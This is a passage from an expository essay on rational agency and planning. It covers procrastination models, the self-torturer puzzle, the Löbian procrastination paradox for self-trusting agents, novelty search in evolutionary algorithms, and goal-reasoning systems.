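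*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another paper by the same three researchers, makes a more limited claim in its title. Staying out of corners makes sense for a robot whose owner hasn't yet given it a task, but once she has, all else is no longer equal. Similarly, Frankfurt argues that someone who tries to suspend all his convictions and remain completely neutral can't even begin to work out what it would be reasonable to care about. More options wouldn't help him, because he would have no way to choose between them.

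### The options that a long-term goal closes

An agent that commits to a long-term goal also gives up options. In the training example, it can't earn anything for three periods, so it would be in trouble if it needed money in period 2. Other losses may last longer. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the ability to find anything else important. He may be completely satisfied and still have less to live for than he could have had, and if he gets tired of chess, he may have nothing. Similarly, Kate's devotion to her husband gives her more to live for, but it also makes him impossible to replace, at least for a long time.

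These risks don't always materialise. Schmidtz mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, children, job, hobbies or home, but lived to eighty-three and published about 1,500 papers.

How much an agent risks by training depends on whether it can go back to what it did before. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that skilled work will still exist in period 4. If a trained agent can always return to simple work, training is worth $7(1+p)$ on average, which is more than 10 if $p$ is above about 43%. If training leaves the agent unfit for simple work, training is worth only $14p$ on average, which is more than 10 only if $p$ is above about 71%. An agent that keeps up its old skills can therefore commit to a long-term goal that is much less certain to work out.

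## When is it rational to avoid or postpone a task?

An agent can keep its options open by leaving a task undone for now. This can be rational if none of the agent's goals requires the task, or if the agent may soon learn that the task is unnecessary. It is irrational if one of the agent's goals requires the task and waiting only makes things worse. An observer often can't tell these cases apart, because in all of them the agent isn't doing the task.

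### Tasks that no goal requires

An agent can drop a task that no longer leads to anything it wants, even if it has already done part of the work. Someone driving to the supermarket only to buy chocolate can turn back after learning that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there. If a client cancels a meeting after an engineer has made half the slides, making the other half would take more work and bring her nothing.

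A task can also serve a goal without being worth the effort, such as getting a cat out from under the sofa when its owner hardly cares whether it comes out. If the engineer skips a fifth read-through of her slides, a colleague who accuses her of avoiding work has to show that the extra check matters more to her goals than she thinks.

### Waiting for news

A woman's sister may come to stay, and the guest room needs cleaning. Cleaning it today would cost 4 units of effort. Tomorrow the sister will decide, and there is an even chance that she will stay at home. If she does come, the woman will have to clean in a hurry, at a cost of 5. Waiting therefore costs

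$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 = 2.5$$

on average, so she should wait. More generally, if a task costs $c$ today and $c'$ tomorrow, and $p$ is the chance that it will turn out to be unnecessary, waiting is better when

$$(1-p)\,c' < c$$

If cleaning costs 4 now and 5 tomorrow, she should wait if the chance of a cancellation is above 20%. If the chance is 50%, she should wait unless cleaning tomorrow would cost more than 8.

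Waiting helps her only because she learns whether her sister is coming. If her sister has already promised to come, waiting raises the cost of cleaning from 4 to 5. If she could find out today with a phone call that costs 1, calling and then cleaning only if necessary would cost 1 + 2 = 3 on average. That is better than cleaning at once but worse than waiting, so she should call only if the call costs less than 0.5.

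It can even be right to wait several times in a row. Say she has four days left, cleaning takes 4, 5, 6 and 7 units of effort on successive days, and each night there is an even chance that her sister cancels. If the woman leaves the cleaning until the last day, she has only a one in eight chance of having to do it, so the average effort is 7/8 of a unit. In an unlucky week she would look like a procrastinator, putting the job off three times and then doing it when it takes the most effort. But she planned this from the start, whereas a procrastinator plans to clean tomorrow and makes the same plan again the next day. She can also say what she is waiting to find out and how it would change what she does.

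### Delay against one's own goal

People often put off tasks that they will certainly have to do and that won't get any easier. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, attribute this to a bias towards the present. They describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off. They present this as a familiar pattern and did not test it experimentally.

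In their model, a person counts what she experiences now in full and multiplies everything later by a number $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is one half, the seven and eight hours count as 3.5 and 4 in February, but as 7 and 4 on 1 April.

Their main example is a worker who has to write a report within four weeks. It will take up a Saturday, so she will miss that week's film, and the films get better each week. The report brings the same reward whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the costs:

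| Saturday | Film she would miss | Cost of writing the report that day | Cost of writing it a week later, counted at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mediocre | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Good | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Great | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | The best | 13 | She has no later Saturday |

A worker without a bias towards the present compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday.

A worker who is biased but doesn't know it puts off the writing until the last Saturday. On the first Saturday, she counts writing now as a loss of 3 and writing next week as a loss of only 2.5, so she goes to the cinema and plans to write next week. A week later the losses are 5 and 4, and the week after that they are 8 and 6.5, so she postpones both times. She therefore misses the film she most wanted to see.

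A worker who has the same bias but foresees her own behaviour reasons backward. She knows that on the third Saturday she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off. Her choice on the second Saturday is therefore between writing it then, which counts as 5, and writing it on the fourth, which counts as 6.5, so she will write it on the second. Knowing this, she can safely see the mediocre film on the first Saturday.

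Impatience alone would not produce these changes of plan. A worker who halved the cost again for each further week of delay would count the four costs as 3, 2.5, 2 and about 1.6, so she would choose the last Saturday at the start and never change her mind.

The worker who doesn't foresee her delays does badly by her own standard, whichever week's preferences we use. On the first Saturday, she would rather write the report that day, at a loss of 3, than on the fourth, which counts as a loss of 6.5. On each later Saturday, she would rather have written it already. It's harder to fault the worker who writes it on the second Saturday, because she prefers that plan on the first Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin still call her delay procrastination, since they judge it from a long-run view that gives every week equal weight.

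Even a small bias toward the present can do great harm to someone who doesn't foresee its effects. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today and 10% more with each week of delay, and a person gives future effort 90% of the weight she gives present effort. Doing the task next week always seems to take 99% as much effort as doing it now, so she keeps putting it off. After 30 weeks, it takes about 17 units. Someone with the same bias who foresaw her own behaviour would wait at most one week, because waiting two weeks would seem to take more effort than doing the task now.

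A better option can also make such a person worse off. Suppose someone could switch to her friend's electricity supplier, which would take 1 unit of effort and save her 2 a day for the next hundred days. If she counts future effort and savings at half their value, waiting a day would save her effort worth 0.5 but lose her savings worth 1, so she switches at once. Now suppose she learns that she could save 5 a day by comparing all the suppliers, which would take 10 units of effort. This is the better plan, but putting it off for a day saves her effort worth 5 and loses her savings worth only 2.5. So every day she plans to compare suppliers tomorrow, and she settles for her friend's supplier only when four days are left.

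Foresight helps with unpleasant tasks, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it can hurt when the activity is pleasant. Suppose a person has a coupon for one of four films, which show on successive Saturdays and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She is biased toward the present, so she counts any later film at half its value. If she doesn't know about her bias, she plans to wait for the last film but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than half of 13. If she does know, she expects to give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 with half of 8 and go then. On the first Saturday, she therefore compares 3 with half of 5 and sees the film worth 3.

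A person who foresees her delays may even start a task too early. In another of their examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and the sports event she would miss gets better each day. Saturday would be the best day to write it. But she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday.

People who foresee their delays have a reason to restrict their later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin take Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people have this foresight. But they also point out that smokers keep predicting they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow, and conclude that most people foresee their behaviour only partly.

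People may procrastinate to avoid bad news about themselves, as well as from a bias towards the present. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* models this motive with simulated agents that decide how hard to work while learning from their progress how competent they are. The agents receive an extra penalty when they lower their opinion of their own competence. Similarly, a student who starts an essay the night before can blame a poor grade on the lack of time. The model reproduces typical patterns of procrastination, so this motive could explain them, but the model doesn't show how often it does. If the student wants to protect her opinion of herself, delay serves that goal but harms another one.

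### The self-torturer

An agent can also ruin its plans through a series of small delays even if it has no bias towards the present. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has settings from 0, where it is off, to 1,000, where the pain is terrible. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and get $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings.

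Each week he seems to have good reason to take the money, since he will feel no worse. But if he does this every week, he ends up with $10 million but in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his comparisons with single bites of food, puffs of smoke and "pleasurable moments of idleness". A student writing a thesis is in a similar position. On almost any day, taking the day off won't turn a good thesis into a bad one, but if she takes every day off, she won't have a thesis.

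The most common solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is close to Bratman's recommendation that people should resist reconsidering their intentions. But if the man plans to stop at 200, then at 200 he will prefer to stop at 201, and nothing prevents him from going on. White (2017) explains that supporters of this approach have to say both what makes a plan reasonable and why the man shouldn't revise it along the way.

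Under standard decision theory, the self-torturer's preferences are irrational because they are circular, so no utility function fits them. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this doesn't explain what he is doing wrong. They discuss a better answer by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who suggest letting him try the settings in different orders and describe each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and the next setting 96% and 4%. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. At some point, the extra money won't make up for the extra pain.

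Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and not about how she would describe it at other times. They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette has the same tiny chance of causing cancer. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100,000 and cancer is as bad as losing a million units of pleasure. Each cigarette then has an expected loss of 10 units. If a cigarette is worth 15 units to her, she should smoke every one she is offered, and if it is worth 5, she should never smoke. Under decision theory, a smoker with stable preferences can't want the next cigarette while also preferring no cigarettes to a lifetime of them. But many people seem to have both preferences, and Tenenbaum and Raffman don't find this obviously irrational.

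Their own solution is that the demand to take the means to one's ends applies to a project as a whole. Many projects are vague, with no exact point at which they succeed or fail. The self-torturer wants a reasonably comfortable life, but no single setting marks the point where it stops being comfortable. If she were offered only one step, she could take the money. Since she faces the whole series, she must stop somewhere before the pain becomes terrible, although no particular stopping point is rationally required. Similarly, a student may take any particular day off, but if she takes every day off, she has failed to take the means to her goal.

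The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also thinks that pairwise preferences leave out part of how people evaluate options. People sort options into categories such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" as well as comparing them. The self-torturer might regard life at any setting up to about 300 as acceptable and life above about 700 as terrible, and be unsure about the settings in between. On Andreou's view, rationality requires him not to end up with a terrible option when he could have had an acceptable one. So he has good reason to stop around 300, with $3 million, even though he would still prefer 301. Similarly, a student can rationally refuse another day off that she would enjoy, because a long series of days off would destroy her chance of a good thesis.

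Critics doubt that vagueness explains these cases. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that people's interest in avoiding pain or writing a good book is graded. A writer wants her book to be better, not just to reach some vague level of "good enough", and each day of work improves it a little. If that is right, she must lose more by taking at least one of her days off than she gains from it. The same reasoning applies to the self-torturer. If numbers can express how good each setting is for him, and setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, then at least one step between them must have made him worse off.

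In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson raises the related worry that vague projects may be just another case of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. Philosophers generally blame the reasoning about vague words, and few conclude that a single grain can be a heap. If vague projects are the same kind of case, they give no reason to revise decision theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's puzzle depends on the sorites, but Elson thinks their argument fails for the self-torturer and wouldn't extend to most vague projects even if it worked.

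The graded view seems right about a thesis, because a day's work leaves more of it done even if no reader could tell. The self-torturer is a harder case, because his pain matters to him only if he feels it. White finds both the plan-based approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete. In practice, though, all these views lead to similar advice for the student. She can't judge each morning how much one day's work matters, so she does better to set a daily target and follow it without reconsidering it.

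### The procrastination paradox

The self-torturer can at least see where his series of choices is heading. Researchers in agent foundations have described an agent that postpones a task forever because it correctly follows rules that look sound at every step. The problem concerns agents that rely on proofs about what they, or improved versions of themselves, will do later. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain it with a button. The agent wants someone to press the button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons as follows:

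1. If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or not.
2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I don't press it then, I must have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway.
4. Whatever I prove is true, so in that case too the button gets pressed.
5. The button therefore gets pressed even if I do nothing now, so I can wait.

At the next step the agent goes through the same reasoning and waits again. It never presses the button.

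The agent goes wrong at step 4, where it trusts its later proofs without checking what they rely on. Each day's proof relies on the next day's, and none relies on the agent actually pressing the button. A committee can fail the same way if each member leaves a letter unanswered because she is sure another member will answer it.

A theorem of logic explains why this trust is dangerous. Write $\Box_T\,\varphi$ for "the theory $T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem states that

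$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

If the agent's theory can prove that its own proofs of "the button gets pressed" are reliable, then the theory can prove that the button gets pressed, whatever the agent does. An agent that trusted its theory about every statement could prove every statement, including contradictions.

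Using ordinary set theory removes the agent's trust in its successors. The agent then can't get past step 4, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. But it also can't justify obviously harmless changes to itself, because it would have to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. AI researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. A good solution has to let the agent trust its successors enough to improve itself without letting it leave everything to them.

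One proposal gives the agent a numbered series of theories, each able to prove only that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with theory 7 can trust a successor that uses theory 6, and so on down to theory 0, which can't justify trusting any successor. The agent can therefore leave the button to a successor at most seven times, but it can also justify only seven changes to itself, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

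An endless series of theories, each proving the next reliable, would remove this limit, but it brings the paradox back. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a proof by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if such a series includes ordinary arithmetic, its theories have only "nonstandard models", so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. Such a theory may be free of contradictions and still prove both that someone presses the button on some day and, for each particular day, that nobody presses it that day.

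*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes an endless series of theories that avoids this because each theory proves only that the next is free of contradictions. This is enough for goals of the form "never", such as never destroying the world, as long as a computation can check whether the world has survived up to a given day. If a successor wrongly proved that the world would never be destroyed, the world would be destroyed on some particular day. The successor's theory could also prove this by checking that day, so it would contradict itself. But if a successor wrongly proved that the button would be pressed some day, no particular day would refute it. The agent therefore can't trust its successor about the button, so it can't use the successor's proof as a reason to wait.

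Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to agents that discount the future. If pressing the button is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing now, because waiting brings at most 0.9. However, discounting also makes anything far enough in the future almost worthless, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether we want this. A discounting agent might consider a wonderful civilisation that lasts a very long time and then dies out almost as good as one that lasts forever.

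Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. The same discussion covers agents that can assign probabilities to the behaviour of agents like themselves. Each must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If all of them are certain of this, none has to press the button, and nothing in the system contradicts their certainty. One participant compares the error to a proof by induction that lacks a first case. The problem disappears if there is a last agent, because that agent has no one to leave the task to.

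*Vingean Reflection* names two designs that avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but finds neither satisfying. The first, the "consistency waterfall", must change itself at every step so that its earlier versions can trust it. The second, "model polymorphism", can trust an exact copy of itself, but only about later decisions and only for some of its goals. Most of the designs also couldn't rely on their own notes. If such an agent proved a difficult result, wrote it in a notebook and read it a week later, it would know that it had proved the result but could not conclude that the result was true.

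### Does the paradox matter outside logic?

Some researchers doubt that real agents could pass a task on forever. A participant in the discussion of reflective oracles found the paradox hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations, which seem very unlikely to arise. The reply was that even in an infinite situation, a person sees at once that she has to press the button, so the formal systems miss something about good reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares think that agents may need something like formal proof to be very confident about their successors' code, so they expect such problems to matter in some form.

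The paradox also requires that waiting does no harm and that the agent is certain its successor will act. If there is a 1% chance that the machine will break down overnight, pressing the button now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99. Nearly every real task carries some risk of this kind.

With a different kind of button, even an agent that reasons correctly can wait forever. Suppose pressing it on day $t$ is worth $1-(1/2)^t$, so the value is 0.5 on day 1, 0.75 on day 2 and closer to 1 every day after that. Waiting one more day is always better, so no day is best, and an agent that insists on the best day will never press it. One of Simon's satisficers could decide that 0.99 is good enough and press it on day 7. Its choice of day is somewhat arbitrary, but pressing the button on any day is better than never pressing it.

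The essay *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better") recommends that agents work on improving their own planning, but an agent that did only this would prepare forever and never achieve anything. The essay argues that a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to its goal, and that realistic planners can watch for such opportunities while improving their position. It treats endless preparation as mainly a problem in toy examples, but notes that agents often come to pursue useful things such as money for their own sake, which could keep them preparing for a long time.

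This rule would settle the case of the button, since pressing it is an obvious action that leads directly to the goal. It doesn't explain how an agent can safely trust its successors, the problem the logicians wanted to solve. It is also less helpful when no action is obvious. One commenter on the essay says that when he doesn't know what to do next in his research, he reads more textbooks and leaves the work to his future self. That may be the right choice, but he could use the same reasoning to postpone the work again next month.

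The rule also needs an exception for cases where waiting will provide useful information. Cleaning the guest room is an obvious action that leads directly to having it ready, so a woman who followed the rule strictly would clean it today, at a disutility of 4. She should wait, because tomorrow she will find out whether her sister is coming, and waiting has a disutility of only 2.5 on average. The agent with the button will learn nothing new by tomorrow, so it should press the button now.

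## Can an agent do well without a fixed goal?

The agents in the examples of postponement all know what they are meant to achieve, but people often start work without knowing this in any detail. A painter may begin a canvas with no picture in mind, and a government may change a tax without deciding what the ideal tax system would look like. Some researchers think this is often the best way to work, because a goal chosen at the start reflects only what the agent knew before it began.

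### Choosing goals along the way

Herbert Simon, who proposed satisficing, discussed designing without final goals in later editions of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. By a final goal he meant a fixed end point, not a goal pursued for its own sake. One of his examples is an oil painter, who adds paint to serve her current goals. Each patch of colour changes the pattern on the canvas, and the new pattern gives her new goals for what to paint next.

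Simon thought the same was true of planning a city or a society. Planners can't foresee what later generations will want, so they are really setting the starting conditions for whoever comes next. A city council planning in 1900 for the year 2000 might have set aside land for stables that no one would need. It would have done better to leave its successors knowledge, money and room to make their own choices, which is another reason to keep options open.

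But leaving one's successors in a good position is also a goal. Simon's argument counts much more against fixing a detailed picture of the result than against having any goal at all. Even the painter needs some standard for deciding which patterns to develop.

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, made a similar case about government policy. He imagined an official using what he called the root method to deal with inflation. The official lists every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and decides how much of one is worth giving up for another. He then compares all possible policies, from strict central control to a completely free market. Lindblom thought that people could do this only for very simple problems.

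Under the alternative, the branch method, the official starts with the aim of keeping prices level and perhaps adds one or two others. He compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and decides what he values as he chooses between them. Suppose inflation is 6% and unemployment is 5%. Policy A would cut inflation to 4% but raise unemployment to 5.5%, while policy B would cut inflation to 5% and leave unemployment unchanged. The official only has to decide whether one more point off inflation is worth half a point of unemployment. He doesn't need to know what he would choose if inflation were 50%, or how much he cares about small savings if both policies affect them equally. A year later he can look at the results and choose again.

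Lindblom's method of small steps fails when an improvement requires one large change. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. It couldn't have moved a tenth of its cars to the right each month, because every step would have been far worse than keeping everyone on the left. Lindblom admitted that his method could overlook excellent policies just because no series of small steps had led towards them. *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment of his work, separates his criticism of comprehensive planning from his argument for small steps, and finds that the criticism has held up well.

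### Plans as resources for action

Simon and Lindblom doubted that people should fix their goals in advance. In the 1980s other researchers questioned how much a plan controls what people do, even when their goal is clear. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, gave the example of a canoeist in her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Before running some rapids, the canoeist may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then cut to the right. Once she is in the rapids, she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The plan helps her get into a good position to use that skill, but it doesn't control how she steers.

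Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers assumed users would follow a plan, so it treated each action as a step in that plan. But it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. If it repeated an instruction, users couldn't tell whether they were supposed to do the step again or had done it wrong the first time. A human helper would have seen their confusion and adapted to it.

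Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program called Pengi on similar ideas. It played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees chasing it. Pengi kept track of a few things that were relevant at the moment, such as the bee chasing the penguin and the block the penguin could kick at that bee, and it had rules for what to do about them. A classical planner would have needed a list of every block and bee, and would have had to search for a sequence of moves while the bees kept moving.

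Agre and Chapman still saw a use for plans. In a later paper they compared a plan to walking directions from a friend. "Take the first right and it'll be on your left" doesn't tell the walker how to avoid a puddle or what to do about a parked van. She has to work out what the directions mean on the street she is in. An agent can likewise use a plan as advice, without executing it like a computer program.

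Much of this is compatible with Bratman's theory, in which plans also leave gaps for the agent to fill in later. It also does not show that agents can do without goals. The canoeist wants to reach the bottom safely. Pengi has a policy, and its programmers knew the aim of the game when they wrote its rules. If the players' task changed to protecting the bees, Pengi would keep kicking ice at them until someone rewrote those rules, whereas a planner would need only a new goal condition.

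### Searching for what is new

A stronger challenge comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which tested evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms create many variants of a program, select some of them and make random changes to produce the next generation. Usually they select the variants that come closest to the goal. In these experiments, they found solutions more often when they selected variants that did something new instead.

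Their simulated robot had to find its way through a maze in a limited time. A small neural network controlled it, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. Under the usual method, a network's score was

$$f = b - d$$

where $d$ is the distance in a straight line from the robot's final position to the exit, and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive.

This score can be misleading. Suppose a dead end stops 10 units from the exit, while the only way out first takes the robot to a point 60 units from the exit. A robot stuck in the dead end scores $b - 10$, while one that has completed the first part of the correct route scores $b - 60$. The algorithm therefore tends to discard the second robot's network and keep producing robots that drive into the dead end. Researchers call such a problem deceptive because changes that raise the score can lead the search away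 from a solution.

Novelty search, the alternative, works as follows:

1. Each network drives the robot, and the algorithm records where the robot stops.
2. The algorithm compares this place with the places where other robots in the current population stopped, and with an archive of earlier ones that were unusual at the time.
3. It gives the network a score for how different its result is, and adds it to the archive if the score is high enough.
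4. It makes altered copies of the highest-scoring networks and starts again, until a robot stops within five units of the exit.

The score of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In the maze, the distance between two behaviours is the square of the distance between the robots' final positions. With $k = 2$, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from the two nearest recorded positions scores $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, while one that stops 10 and 20 units from them scores $(100 + 400)/2 = 250$. The first robot to enter the dead end therefore scores highly, but once many have stopped there, the next one scores almost nothing. A robot that has started along the correct route now scores better than that one, even though it is further from the exit.

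Lehman and Stanley compared the two methods on two mazes, and added a third method that chose networks at random:

| Rule for selecting networks | Easier maze: runs solved | Harder maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Most novel | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search, which rewards new behavior rather than progress toward a goal, needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the easier maze, compared with 56,000 for the method that rewarded progress. In the harder maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing at random.

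The researchers also tried both methods on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. Rewarding distance tends to favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible. Novelty search rewards a robot for falling in a new way, and after it has found several, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for longer. Over 50 runs, its best robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those selected for distance. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance.

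### What novelty search still needs from a goal

These results depend on how many different things the agent can do. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, so a robot could wander into the empty space outside. There it could always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding progress succeeded in 2.

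The results of novelty search also depend on what the designer counts as different. The researchers got good results when they compared robots by where they stopped, even if they recorded this only roughly. But when they treated two robots as the same if they stopped equally far from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because a robot on the correct route could look the same as one in a distant dead end. If they had counted only how often the robots turned, the search would probably have found many new ways of spinning. The designer chose final positions because she knew the task was to reach a place, so the goal influenced the search even though no robot earned points for approaching the exit.

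The search also needs a way to recognise success. The algorithm checked whether each robot had reached the exit and ended the search when one had. Without this check, it would have gone on producing robots that stopped in new corners. The researchers removed the reward for apparent progress but kept the goal as a condition for stopping.

That reward probably caused the trouble. Korf found a similar problem with the small Rubik's Cube, where arrangements that looked nearly solved were further from the solution than average. An agent can keep its goal and use a better measure of progress, or follow several measures at once. Other researchers have since solved deceptive problems by splitting the objective into parts and selecting variants that do well on different parts, without rewarding novelty.

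Lehman and Stanley's *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) suggested that searching for a fixed objective may limit what a search can achieve. Their later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, applies this idea to human invention. One of its examples is rock and roll, which developed out of jazz and blues although nobody had set out to create it. The example shows that people can reach something valuable without aiming at it, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because listeners have forgotten most of the musical experiments that led nowhere. The musicians also had goals of their own, such as pleasing an audience, and audiences selected which new sounds survived.

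Lehman and Stanley themselves warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective. Novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution, so they suggested using it to find a rough solution and then refining that solution with an ordinary objective. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment and found that rewarding novelty alone led to a solution fastest, while rewarding both novelty and progress toward the goal led to more exact solutions.

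A later method, MAP-Elites, which Mouret developed with Jeff Clune, divides possible behaviours into categories and keeps the best example found in each. If the task is to produce walking robots, one category might contain those that hop on the left leg. A hopper that moves at 0.5 metres a second replaces one that moves at 0.4. A two-legged walker that moves at 2 metres a second doesn't replace the hopper, because it belongs to a different category. The hopper stays in the collection and might later lead to something better.

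A collection of varied solutions can be useful when circumstances change. In 2015 Mouret, Clune and two colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a collection of thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried promising gaits from the collection and within two minutes had usually found one that worked. The researchers had not known in advance which gait it would need. They still needed to measure the quality of each gait by its speed, and the robot needed the same measure to choose among them.

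### Agents that change their own goals

In novelty search, the designer still decides what counts as success. Researchers in goal reasoning want the agent to decide which goal to pursue at any time. Aha (2018) explains in *Goal Reasoning* that this matters when a human operator isn't always available and no one can list the right goal for every situation in advance. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks and run into fishing nets, currents or other vehicles that its operators didn't anticipate.

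Aha's group uses a cycle of four steps, which starts when the agent notices that something has not gone as its plan predicted. Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car with a similar design, in a collection of workshop papers edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), *Goal Reasoning*. The car is following a route through a city when it starts to turn a corner on a patch of ice:

| Step | What the agent does | What happens on the ice |
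|---|---|---|
| Detect a discrepancy | Compares what it observes with what it expected | The car steers into the corner but doesn't turn as it should |
| Explain it | Looks for a likely cause | The tyres have lost their grip |
| Form a goal | Chooses a goal that suits the new situation | Regain control and avoid a crash |
| Manage goals | Decides which goal to pursue now | Suspend the route until the car is under control |

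A version of the car without this cycle turned the wheel further, its normal way of correcting course, and crashed into a building on the far corner. The car with the cycle steered in the direction it was sliding and braked. It missed the turn, stopped beyond the ice and worked out a new route to its destination. It also compared the skid with ordinary driving, identified the ice as the difference and drove around the next patch.

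Bobrow and colleagues had given the car its safety goals as background goals to bring forward in an emergency, and the car kept its larger goal of reaching the destination. Arguably, then, it only changed its sub-goals. Some critics make this objection to the whole field. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues report an argument in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* that goal reasoning is just planning at several levels of abstraction, and that researchers don't need a separate idea. They add that ordinary planners already generate and select goals whenever an action has a precondition that doesn't yet hold.

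They still think the field has a distinct problem to solve, and use adventure games to illustrate it. A player opens doors, collects objects and talks to characters, and takes on new quests along the way. The rules are simple and every action has a predictable result, so a classical planner could complete any one quest. But the planner takes its goal as given and has no systematic way to switch to another.

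The critics are right about the car. A single utility function could rank a crash far below a late arrival, and an agent that maximised it would give up the turn for the same reason. Goal reasoning may still be the more practical design, because the car can react to the skid without comparing every possible journey. The adventure player's case is less clear. If she wants to finish the game, each quest is a sub-goal. If she takes on whatever quest comes up, something other than a higher goal must determine which one she pursues.

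In its simplest form, goal revision is a function

$$\beta(s, g) = g'$$

which takes the current situation $s$ and the current goal $g$ and returns the next goal $g'$. Aha describes several ways to supply such a function. A designer can rank the goals, as Bobrow's team did, or build in motives that produce goals when they become strong enough. A program can also learn the function, and one team used reinforcement learning to teach a program which goals to give its units in a strategy game. In that case a reward does the work that a higher goal would otherwise do.

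The function itself doesn't make a revision sensible. An agent that responds to every setback by switching to whichever goal is now easiest to reach will, like the agent that kept interrupting its training course, achieve nearly all its goals but never finish anything difficult. Judging that it revises its goals badly requires a standard that stays the same while the goals change. The standard may be a higher goal, a reward or the designer's purpose, and it can be loose, such as "don't abandon a project because of one bad day".

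Aha gives a human example from *The Force Awakens*, a Star Wars film in which a soldier of the evil empire sees something horrific and joins the resistance. He may have replaced his final goal. He may equally have cared about innocent people all along and learned only then that serving the empire meant killing them, in which case he changed only his means. Telling which is true would require knowing what he would do if the empire stopped killing innocent people.

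### Do people plan, or copy people who seem to plan?

The soldier at least seems to think about where his actions lead. According to one sceptical account of human behaviour, people rarely do this when the consequences are far away. On this view, apparent long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from one another, rather than a search through a world model. People still have good general skills for dealing with their immediate surroundings under this account, and some occasionally reason backward from a distant goal.

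A man who orders his favourite cake a week in advance might have considered various actions and predicted that ordering would lead to cake. According to the sceptic, he has instead learned from other people that one can order food ahead, and thinking about cake triggers the habit. Someone who likes cake just as much but has never picked up this habit may never think of ordering it. The sceptic adds that because the cake arrives a week after the order, it is hard to see how the man's brain could have learned by trial and error that ordering led to the cake.

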